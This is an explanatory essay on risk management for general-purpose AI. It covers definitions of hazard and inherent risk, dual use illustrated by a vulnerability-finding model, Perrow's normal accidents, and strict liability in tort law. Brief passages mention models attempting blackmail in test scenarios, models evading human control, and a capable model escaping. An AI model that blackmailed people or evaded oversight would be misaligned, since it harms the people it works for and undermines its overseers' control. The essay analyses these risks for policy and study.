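# Inherent risk in powerful technologies and risk management for general-purpose AI

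## What risk, hazard and inherent risk mean

Risk management means working out how a product, activity or organisation could cause or suffer harm, judging how likely and serious that harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level that people are prepared to accept. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers, banks and insurers all depend on it. Its methods developed mostly around technologies with a known purpose, such as a reactor that makes electricity or an infusion pump that delivers a drug.

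Developers and regulators are now trying to apply the same methods to general-purpose AI, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The methods don't always fit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most risk management standards for AI predate such systems and address narrow AI systems. The effort rests on an older claim that powerful technologies carry a danger that no amount of care can remove, so people can only manage it. Testing this claim requires careful definitions, because "risk" and "inherent" each have more than one technical meaning and an argument can switch between meanings unnoticed.

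### The circular saw

The spinning blade of a hand-held circular saw is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. The harm is an injury, such as a cut hand. A guard over the blade is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The guard cannot cover the whole blade, since part of it has to touch the wood, and the risk that remains with the guard in place is called the residual risk.

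This usage follows *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Engineers usually call it Guide 51. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm if one does.

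Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit. Suppose a carpenter makes 2,000 cuts a year, the saw slips once in 10,000 cuts, and without a guard one slip in ten ends with the blade in the carpenter's hand. The expected number of injuries is

2,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.02 a year,

or one every fifty years. A guard that changes the last factor to one in a hundred brings the figure down to 0.002, one injury in five hundred years. That is the probability side only. A nick and a lost finger differ in severity, and the word "combination" leaves open how to put the two sides together. Many assessors multiply them, which gives a frequent small injury and a very rare catastrophe the same score if the products happen to match.

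A serious hazard can pose little risk. A saw locked in a cupboard is still sharp, but it poses almost no risk. In the *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the level of a hazard depends on how bad the harm could be and how many people it could reach, while risk also includes how likely the harm is.

Writers on AI often confuse hazard with risk. A model's skill at finding flaws in software is a hazard, because someone could use it to break into computers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. The paper counts such capabilities as sources of risk and treats a capability score, such as a result on a hacking test, as one input to an estimate. The estimate itself has to be in units of harm and likelihood,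 which requires knowing who would attack, which targets they would choose and how the attack would lead to damage.

Harm covers injury or damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. ISO/IEC's list includes human health, property and the environment, but not institutions. OPSS uses a longer list that includes psychological injury, infrastructure, animals and economic loss. A broader definition makes sense for AI because large amounts of forged evidence could damage a court system without injuring anyone.

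ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry tolerable risk. They advise standards drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because a buyer may take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk.

### Two definitions of risk

The other standard definition of risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from ISO's general standard *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018). An effect is any deviation from the expected, and it may be good, bad or both. For a company that makes saws, risk includes a swing in the price of steel, a lawsuit from an injured carpenter, and the chance that a new saw guard sells better than planned.

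The standard concerns risks that organisations face, and the definition works well for that purpose. A board weighing a new product has to consider gains and losses together. If it counted only injuries, it would miss most of what could ruin or enrich the firm.

Danger to the public fits this definition less well, because the objectives are the organisation's own. The carpenter's hand counts to the extent that the company has made its customers' safety an objective, as a conscientious company will, or expects injuries to cost it money. ISO's companion vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full, has a note connecting objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, and anyone a decision can affect is an interested party. So the definition allows an organisation to count danger to the public but doesn't require it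 to. It also counts benefits to one party and injuries to another together.

The difference matters when an organisation decides how to respond to a risk. The options in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text include sharing the risk with another party, for instance through insurance, and taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. Insurance protects the saw maker's finances but doesn't prevent injury to the user's hand. Ziosi and colleagues leave out responses such as transferring or accepting a risk because they do not themselves reduce harm. They take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content. Touzet and colleagues also prefer the harm-based definition, arguing that the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society at large. They add that many experts object to counting good outcomes as risk. OPSS uses a separate word, "opportunity",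 for a possible good outcome.

An AI developer's risk register could therefore follow ISO 31000 and still rank a delayed launch above a small chance of serious harm to strangers. Readers have to find out whose losses the register includes. The likelihood and severity of harm is the better measure of danger to the public, and "risk" without qualification means this from here on.

### Two meanings of "inherent"

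In ordinary English, an inherent quality is one that cannot be removed from the thing that has it. Walter Ehrlich, a South African risk consultant, defends this meaning in *Inherent Risk*, an opinion piece for the Institute of Risk Management South Africa (IRMSA). His main example is dynamite. People can control where and when it explodes through careful storage, transport and handling, but they cannot remove its capacity to explode. He puts venomous snakes and skydiving in the same class. A saw also belongs there, because a blade too blunt to hurt anyone is also too blunt to cut wood.

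Ehrlich concludes that inherent risk "cannot be eliminated at all". In Guide 51's vocabulary, however, dynamite's fixed property is its hazard, while the risk depends on how well it is stored. A European guideline quoted by OPSS likewise describes a hazard as an "intrinsic property" of a product. ISO/IEC also write that some level of risk is inherent in products or systems, so there is good authority for the looser usage. Still, the claim is clearer in two parts: a danger belongs to the technology itself, and some risk from that danger will remain whatever people do. The second part needs its own argument, even if the first is true.

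Auditors and corporate risk managers use the phrase differently. For them, inherent risk is the level of risk before safeguards, which they usually call controls, are applied. *Inherent and Residual Risk*, guidance from the state government of Tennessee, compares it to water above a filter. The filter is the set of management controls, and the smaller pool underneath is the residual risk. Risk that is inherent in this sense isn't necessarily permanent, since a control such as a lock may eliminate it.

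The phrase "before controls" does not describe any one state of affairs. The FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk* (FAIR is a method for quantifying risk, mainly in information security) gives the example of a financial firm that believes its treasury carries more inherent risk than its staff cafeteria. Without any controls, the cafeteria would have no sanitation, no food preservation and no check on who gets hired as a cook. People could die of food poisoning, which is arguably as bad as losing the cash. Nearly every process is "high risk" by this test, so the test can't be used to rank them. The article also reports that when people who rate inherent risk are asked to describe the world without controls that they have in mind, their descriptions always include plenty of controls.

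As a result, organisations use quite different baselines. *Inherent risk assessment*, part of the guidance for the Australian government's AI impact assessment tool, defines inherent risk as the level of risk under standard operating conditions, with existing baseline controls in place. Residual risk is what remains after new or additional controls are applied. The FAIR Institute author proposes defining inherent risk as the risk when key controls fail. An analyst would measure current risk, identify the controls that matter most, and repeat the analysis without them, singly or in groups. However, the FAIR Institute's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* attributes a definition close to the Australian one to Jack Jones, the creator of the FAIR model.

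The saw example shows how much this matters. Suppose the carpenter's training and a trigger that stops the blade on release also count as controls, and that without them the saw would slip once in 1,000 cuts instead of once in 10,000. The same saw then has three inherent risks (the numbers are again invented).

| Baseline | Controls that count as working | "Inherent" injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
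| Before any action to alter the risk, as in *Inherent and Residual Risk* | none | 0.2 |
| Key control fails, as the FAIR Institute author proposes | training, trigger | 0.02 |
| Existing controls in place, as in *Inherent risk assessment* | training, trigger, guard | 0.002 |

With all three controls in place, the carpenter faces 0.002 injuries a year, whichever row is the baseline. But a manager who starts from the first row can report a hundredfold reduction, and one who starts from the second can report a tenfold reduction. On the Australian baseline, a manager can report no reduction until someone adds another safeguard. In the IRMSA piece, Ehrlich suspects that some firms measure inherent risk so that executives can congratulate themselves on the drop.

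Many firms calculate residual risk by subtracting a score for their controls from a score for inherent risk. For example, if inherent risk is 8 and the controls score 4, the residual risk is 4. The FAIR Institute author objects that these scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank things, like places in a race, so subtracting one from another produces a number with no clear meaning.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO's vocabulary has entries for hazard and residual risk but none for inherent risk, and according to IRMSA the experts on ISO's committee could not agree on one. A workable rule is to call inherent risk the risk before anyone applies the safeguards under assessment, and to list those safeguards every time. Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and an assessor may treat that training as a safeguard or as part of the product. If it counts as part of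 the product, the model's inherent risk is rated lower, though the model itself is the same. Similarly, under the Australian baseline, an agency with strong existing controls would record a lower inherent risk for a chatbot than an agency with weak ones. That is reasonable when each agency only wants to know what more it should do, but it makes their ratings useless for comparing chatbots.

The term "residual risk" is less disputed. However, according to a note in ISO's vocabulary, it can include unidentified risk, so a list of known remaining dangers may be incomplete.

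Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given AI system and the risk in a stated baseline without it. People disagree about how much marginal risk should count in decisions about acceptable risk.

### What makes an AI system general-purpose

Narrow AI systems do one kind of task, such as filtering spam or reading chest X-rays. General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks, including tasks its developer did not plan for. The same chatbot can translate a contract, tutor a child in algebra, write a program and look for security holes in someone else's. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the models it refers to change as new ones appear.

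Ziosi and colleagues quote a shorter definition from an international scientific report, which describes a general-purpose system as one that has learned patterns from a large amount of data and can therefore do "a variety of tasks". This definition is adequate, but spam filters also learn from a lot of data. The important part for risk management is the variety of tasks, especially those that nobody planned.

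The usual risk management methods begin with a product's intended use. ISO/IEC define this by the information that comes with the product or, failing that, by generally understood patterns of use. They also define reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Both are easy to state for a saw. Its intended use is cutting wood, and a foreseeable misuse is wedging the guard open to save time. A general-purpose model has no comparably specific intended use, and the list of possible misuses has no obvious end. Ziosi and colleagues note that what the model can do also depends on how users prompt it and which other tools they connect to it, so two customers with the same model may face different hazards.

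### The steps of risk management

Risk management standards differ in detail but follow the same basic sequence. An organisation first sets the scope and the risk criteria, which are the rules for how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies hazards and how they could lead to harm, analyses how likely and severe the harm would be, and evaluates the result against the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and assesses it again. It monitors throughout, because both the product and the knowledge about it change.

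## The argument that powerful tools carry inherent risk

Dynamite can always explode, but this fact alone doesn't show that some risk will remain whatever people do. The full argument has five steps:

1. A powerful tool can bring about large changes in the world.
2. The ability that makes the tool useful also serves harmful ends, and it magnifies mistakes.
3. No known safeguard removes all of the harm and keeps all of the use.
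4. So some risk remains for as long as people use the tool.
5. Where the possible harm is large, people should manage that risk.

"Inherent" has its everyday meaning here, not the auditors' one.

The first step is nearly true by definition, since a tool that couldn't change much wouldn't count as powerful. Whether a particular tool is powerful is an empirical question. The second and third steps are also empirical, and the third could become false if someone invents a better safeguard. The fourth is an inference. The fifth is evaluative, because it tells people what they should do and depends on which harms they regard as large.

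The inference has a gap, because a safeguard might remove all of the harm while giving up only some of the use. If a factory replaces a toxic solvent with a harmless one that works more slowly, no risk from the toxic solvent remains. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the extreme case of a chemical plant that is safe because nobody builds it, but that also produces nothing. The premises therefore support the slightly weaker conclusion that people who want every benefit of a powerful tool have to accept some risk. Once they have taken the precautions that require no sacrifice, they can lower the risk further only by giving something up.

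Even if the repaired argument is sound, the remaining risk may be tiny. The benefits, which the premises don't estimate, may also far outweigh it. Nor does the argument justify any particular rule. Someone could accept all five steps and still oppose a licence, a mandatory test and a ban on release, since each would need separate evidence that it prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks.

Most of the dispute is about whether safeguards fall short. Deliberate misuse is one reason to think they do, and accidents are another.

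### Dual use

A dual-use technology serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A recent example comes from software security. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company considers better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reports that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

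These are the developer's own figures, and a developer has reasons to make its model sound impressive. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports further improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into specially prepared systems, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The tests confirm that the model is unusually good at attacking, though they don't confirm the number of flaws.

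The model's ability to find flaws makes it good at both attack and defence. A defender looks for a flaw, checks that it is real (often by writing code that exploits it), and then repairs it. An attacker does the same work except for the repair. If Anthropic removed this ability, the model would be useless to both.

Anthropic decided against general release and instead gave access to a group of partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Before offering models of this class more widely, it wanted safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It expected these safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work too, and promised a verification programme for affected professionals. In October 2026 it expanded that programme to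 three tiers of access, with less blocking for security professionals who qualify.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A safety system that looks only at the content of the request will therefore turn away some legitimate users and let some attackers through, wherever the developer draws the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 requests from defenders and 10 from attackers, all asking in the same words for flaws in a piece of software. Because the wording is identical, even a better content filter can't separate the two groups, so it must either help the 10 attackers or refuse the 1,000 defenders.

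The paper's remedy is to check the user, for example through an institutional affiliation or the kind of identity check that banks perform. If a check clears 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, 50 defenders lose access and one attacker gets in. This is far better than either of the other outcomes, but "solve" is too strong a word because the check still allows some harm and blocks some legitimate use.

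The 50 defenders matter as well. The programmer antirez complains that open-source maintainers outside the access programmes will miss flaws they could otherwise find, while determined attackers will get hold of strong models or train open ones for the purpose. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers to apply for access, but every restriction of this kind leaves out somebody with a good reason to use the model.

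Dual use is therefore a strong reason to doubt that any safeguard is complete, at least where the harmful task and the useful one are the same. It is a weak reason where the tasks differ, since a model can, for example, refuse to produce sexual images of children without losing any legitimate use.

### Normal accidents

Powerful tools can also do great harm when everyone means well and nobody makes a serious mistake. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) made it famous. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

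His theory combines two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or expected, so the people in charge can't see what is happening or can't immediately understand it. Tight coupling means that each part is closely linked to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest.

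Perrow's accidents require both an unexpected combination of failures and tight coupling. According to *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, the combination isn't enough if there is time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. Tight coupling removes that time. At Three Mile Island, a small local fault combined with operators' misunderstanding of what the plant was doing, and the crisis grew so fast that the plant came close to a disastrous release of radiation.

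Perrow argues that adding backups makes a system more complex and encourages people to take risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues point out that the piece was there as an additional safety feature. The space shuttle Challenger had a second sealing ring in case the first one failed, but the first ring's failure caused the second to fail. Leveson and colleagues add that managers approved the fatal cold-weather launch partly because they trusted the backup.

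Perrow concluded that nobody should build systems of this kind if an accident would be extremely serious. This goes much further than saying that people should manage the risk.

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations with hazardous work and few disasters. According to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, the project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. An early study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), examined flight operations on aircraft carriers. The group later described what it called high-reliability organisations, which have deep technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from small problems. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking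 sailor can call off a landing. If the researchers are right, good organisation can keep a dangerous system safe for a very long time, and the accidents Perrow described aren't inevitable.

Leveson and colleagues think both sides misjudged the systems they wrote about. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers keep it loosely coupled. The designers divide the sky into sectors with few links between them and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. The organisations in these studies also had nearly complete knowledge of their technology, which changed slowly, and safety was their purpose or close to it.

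Frontier AI developers work under very different conditions from carrier crews. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within a few months. Like its competitors, it also earns money by selling access to its models. The habits of a carrier crew may well be worth copying, but the safety record of carriers is poor evidence that those habits would be enough for AI developers.

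The accident record also fits Perrow's theory poorly. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and manufacturing as neither. But Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial aircraft had very few accidents, while oil refineries and chemical plants had many. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems simple because they had few accidents, which would make his argument circular.

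The more basic objection is that Perrow treated backups as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify the design or loosen the links between parts. This is called inherently safer design. For example, connectors that only fit the right socket prevent wiring errors without adding complexity. However, Leveson and colleagues accept that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is why engineers don't always choose them. This leaves Perrow with a weaker claim, which fits the repaired argument well, that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents and that reducing them usually lowers performance somewhat.

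Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works correctly. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its legs unfolded during the descent and produced a brief false signal that engineers had expected. The software followed its specification, read the signal as a touchdown, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The designers had failed to consider how the legs and the software would interact.

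An AI model can be part of a loosely or a tightly coupled system, depending on what its owner connects it to. A person who reads each email a chatbot drafts before sending it has time to catch a mistake. There is much less time when an AI agent, which acts by itself through other software, changes a company's database and other programs immediately act on the change.

### Whether the danger belongs to the model or its setting

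If so much depends on the setting, calling the model itself dangerous may be a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about an AI model make no sense without a specified context.

The main example for this argument is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A developer could only be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing emails at all.

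The argument extends to biological weapons. Most questions a would-be attacker would ask are about general biology, so guaranteeing that a model never helped would mean having it refuse all bioengineering requests. Even a model that produced only true statements could help a propagandist, who could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They think training models to refuse has some use, but they want the main defences to be elsewhere, such as in the email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses that already catch phishing.

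In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the place where people use it. He writes that deciding between them takes care in each case and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than the titles suggest. They originally listed intimate images made without consent among their exceptions, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still consider it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because the loss is modest, whereas blocking all emails would be absurd. By this reasoning, a developer should act on the model when the harm prevented is worth the legitimate use lost, a position O'Keefe could accept.

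The case of Mythos Preview supports O'Keefe's side. Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public before it knew what any particular user wanted, and this was a sensible precaution given what the model could do to widely used software. The precaution also depended on facts outside the model, such as how many flaws were still unfixed and how quickly maintainers could fix them. But those facts were much the same for every user, so Anthropic could consider them without knowing the context of each request.

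Safety engineers have long had reasons to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a property of a whole system rather than of any single component, and the Mars lander is an example of why. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast two traditions. Engineers who assess a self-driving car consider the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, which the paper calls downstream safety. People who work on frontier AI safety typically consider features that matter in any application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb, which the paper calls upstream safety.

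Distinguishing hazard from risk can reconcile the argument that powerful tools carry inherent risk with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to it. A model carries the same hazard wherever it is used, but the risk depends on who has access and how well other people have protected their systems. The argument therefore applies to the use of a model in a particular setting and doesn't justify a risk score for the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor strengthen the argument's point about the shortcomings of safeguards, because they show why no amount of training would teach a model to tell a marketing email from a phishing email.

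Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences such as email scanners, which protect people from phishing and take nothing away from those who use a model to write. These defences still involve a trade-off because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, they place a great burden on the rest of society. Now that AI can produce realistic video, for example, everyone has to find new ways of judging whether a recording is genuine, including people who never used the model.

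### Whether a powerful tool can lower total risk

A tool can be dangerous and still make the world safer. Suppose criminals exploit 100 software flaws a year. A new model helps defenders repair 60 of them in time, but it also helps criminals exploit 20 others that they would never have found. The total falls from 100 to 60, so the public is much better off with the model even though it caused 20 attacks.

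Project Glasswing is Anthropic's bet on this outcome. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model so that defenders could find flaws before attackers acquired a similar tool, which it expected to happen fairly soon. It also argues that AI can help write new software with far fewer flaws.

After a flaw is found, someone has to repair it. By the day of the announcement, maintainers had repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later that it had known about the flaw without giving attackers the details before a repair was ready. If a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, anyone else who gets a similar model in the meantime could find and exploit the unrepaired ones. A head start therefore helps defenders, but it helps less when maintainers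 are short of staff or have no access to the model.

*Project Glasswing* does not settle how the balance will turn out, because a count of flaws found does not measure the attacks that defenders prevented or the attacks that similar models will make possible. Even a clearly favourable balance would be compatible with the argument, which does not depend on powerful tools doing more harm than good. In the invented example, people would still have good reason to prevent the 20 new attacks if they could do so without losing the 60 repairs. The objection succeeds only against people who conclude that we would be safer without a tool simply because it carries risk, since they leave out the harm that the tool prevents.

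### What separates a hammer from frontier AI

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because every tool can be misused. A hammer that can drive nails can also crack a skull, and no safeguard removes the second ability while keeping the first. Hammers therefore always carry some risk, yet nobody thinks they need a safety regime.

The claim that some risk remains establishes little on its own, because it is also true of a hammer. The argument excludes hammers only because it is about powerful tools and large harms. *Book Review*, a review of *Normal Accidents*, quotes Perrow's description of enterprises that could kill hundreds of people at one blow, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions. Leveson and colleagues similarly observe that a plant that makes toxic chemicals is more dangerous than one that makes teddy bears, however complicated the teddy bear factory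 may be. So anyone who applies the argument to AI has to show that the possible harm is large, not just that people can misuse AI.

The most obvious difference between simple and powerful tools is scale. A person with a hammer can attack one victim at a time, and each blow takes effort. A flaw in a popular operating system exists on every computer running the affected version, so one discovery can expose a huge number of people.

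Frontier models are also fast. Anthropic's search took a few weeks and found flaws that decades of human review had missed. Speed helps defenders too, but it leaves less time to notice and respond to a mistake or an attack. In Perrow's theory, that lack of time turns a fault into a disaster.

Mistakes with AI models are hard to undo because the models can be copied. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can easily copy them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, notes that nobody can recall such a model after release. Users can also get around its built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). A hammer maker can't easily recall its hammers either, but a stolen model, unlike a stolen hammer, can be copied and run on thousands of machines within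 days.

The last difference is that AI can act with little or no human direction, whereas a hammer stops when its owner puts it down. Mythos Preview identified nearly all of the flaws it reported, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering. People still chose to start the search, but the amount of harm no longer depends on how many skilled people an attacker can recruit or how long they can keep working. An error can also continue for some time before anyone checks.

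None of these features is unique to AI. Computer viruses copy themselves and spread without a user, and electricity and computers in general are closer comparisons than hammers. Frontier AI is unusual in combining all four features in a tool that can also do many kinds of skilled work. The features also vary a lot between models. For example, a small model that corrects spelling is fast and easy to copy but has little power to harm anyone.

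The danger also varies with the type of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor report that when they and others assessed the marginal risk of openly released models, they found a low risk for automated discovery of software flaws and a substantial one for fake intimate images. The software finding dates from about two years before Mythos Preview and may not hold for a model that skilled. The image finding concerned a much less impressive ability, which was already doing harm when few people would have called the models powerful.

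## Whether frontier AI stays dangerous when everyone takes care

For two centuries American courts have had to decide which activities remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The question arises in tort law, which lets injured people claim money from whoever harmed them. They normally have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But under a rule called strict liability, people who carry out an "abnormally dangerous" activity have to pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a nearby dynamite blast and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger.

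Reasonable care doesn't include every possible precaution. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) describes Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blasting firm could spend $1 million on barriers to remove a 1% chance of $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so the firm may reasonably do without the barriers. If the damage happens anyway, the neighbours bear the loss under a negligence rule, and the firm bears it under strict liability.

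### How courts recognise an abnormally dangerous activity

Courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Section 520 of the second Restatement lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- how likely the activity is to harm other people or their property
- how great the harm is likely to be
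- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the place is
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

Section 20 of the third Restatement has only two conditions, neither of which mentions the activity's value. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

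The best-known modern case began in January 1979, when the chemical company American Cyanamid filled a leased tank car in Louisiana with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and highly toxic. The car was on its way to New Jersey when workers at a rail yard just south of Chicago saw fluid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. The authorities evacuated the nearby homes. About a quarter of the load had leaked, and the state ordered the yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, to carry out a clean-up that cost $981,022.75.

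The railroad sued Cyanamid. *Ind. Harbor Belt R. Co. v. Am. Cyanamid Co* (1981), an early opinion in the case from the Northern District of Illinois, records the railroad's argument that shipping acrylonitrile is intrinsically dangerous however careful the shipper is. The district court eventually agreed, reasoning that care could not completely eliminate the risk of a spill and that a yard beside homes was the wrong place to take that risk.

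In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990), Judge Richard Posner reversed that decision on appeal. As Sykes recounts, Posner thought it made sense to ask first whether care could have prevented the accident. Acrylonitrile doesn't corrode a tank or otherwise escape from a sound one, so the leak "was caused by carelessness", no matter whose, and a well-maintained car is very unlikely to spill. Negligence law could therefore deal with such accidents.

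Posner contrasted the leak with an accident in New York in 1822, when a balloonist landed in a vegetable garden and a crowd running to rescue him trampled the vegetables. The balloonist had to pay for them although he hadn't been careless, since nobody at the time could land a balloon at an exact spot. Even when more care wouldn't help, strict liability gives people a reason to do less of an activity or move it somewhere safer, as the balloonist could have done by flying outside the city.

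Sykes considers the outcome sensible but doubts that the Restatement's factors are a good way to choose between the two rules. He would have preferred to dismiss the claim because the railroad was in the shipping business and had accepted its risks. The case is therefore a weaker guide to claims by strangers who had not accepted the risks.

Posner wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Nobody disputed that acrylonitrile's toxicity is a hazard, but the court wanted to know how much risk would remain after people handled it properly. Auditors measure inherent risk before safeguards, whereas courts look at the residual risk after reasonable ones. A chemical can therefore carry a very high inherent risk in the auditors' sense even if handling it is not abnormally dangerous in the legal sense.

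The two courts also disagreed about how much risk has to remain for an activity to be abnormally dangerous. The district court asked whether care could eliminate the risk completely, while Posner asked whether more than a negligible risk would remain. Posner's question is more useful because care almost never eliminates risk completely, so nearly every hazardous industry would qualify under the district court's standard.

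### Applying the tests to training and release

By the same reasoning, a model's skill at hacking or biology doesn't show that developing it is abnormally dangerous. A court would have to look at what a careful developer does with the model. It might apply the six factors like this:

| Factor | Training and testing | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Disputed; depends on the model's abilities and what it can connect to | Disputed; also depends on who gets access |
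| Severity | Potentially great if a capable model escapes or thieves copy it | Potentially great because one model reaches so many people |
| Risk left after care | Some, since developers can't predict everything a model will do | Some, for the same reason and because safeguards miss some misuse |
| Uncommon activity | Yes, very few firms can afford it | Yes for developers, though using the models is common |
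| Unsuitable place | Yes if the model can reach the internet, less so on an isolated network | Hard to apply, since people can use the model almost anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value | Hard to judge, since most of the value comes later | Depends on the model; many uses are valuable |

Misuse and accidents raise different problems under the third Restatement. An attacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers isn't taking reasonable care, so the attack is poor evidence of a risk that remains when everyone does. Courts have reasoned similarly about guns. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes a Restatement comment that the danger comes from the improper use of guns, not their sale. Courts have generally refused for this reason to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable.

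Accidents fit the test better. Even if a developer tested a model thoroughly and a customer used it sensibly, the model might still do something harmful that neither expected. Whether this risk is "highly significant" is much less clear. Ramakrishnan cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail in artificial scenarios, but notes that researchers disagree about what the experiments show. There is also no accident record for frontier models as long as the one for blasting.

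Weil thinks the other condition is easy to meet because training and deploying frontier models requires so much computing power that these activities are clearly not in common usage. The district court's decision in the acrylonitrile case supports this reading, since the court counted how many people took part in an activity, not how often it happened. Ramakrishnan replies that many more developers, including some outside the United States, will soon be able to build models with dangerous abilities. If so, the activity could become too common to meet the condition while the danger is spreading.

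The doctrine could therefore cover accidents with the most capable models, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it does. The argument is weaker for misuse and weakest for models with modest abilities.

### The case for strict liability

Weil's main concern is harm that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence law "has no purchase" on failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so the victim would have to bear the loss. Weil expects the risk condition to be disputed, but he rejected a critic's claim that even he thought frontier AI very unlikely to fit the legal definition.

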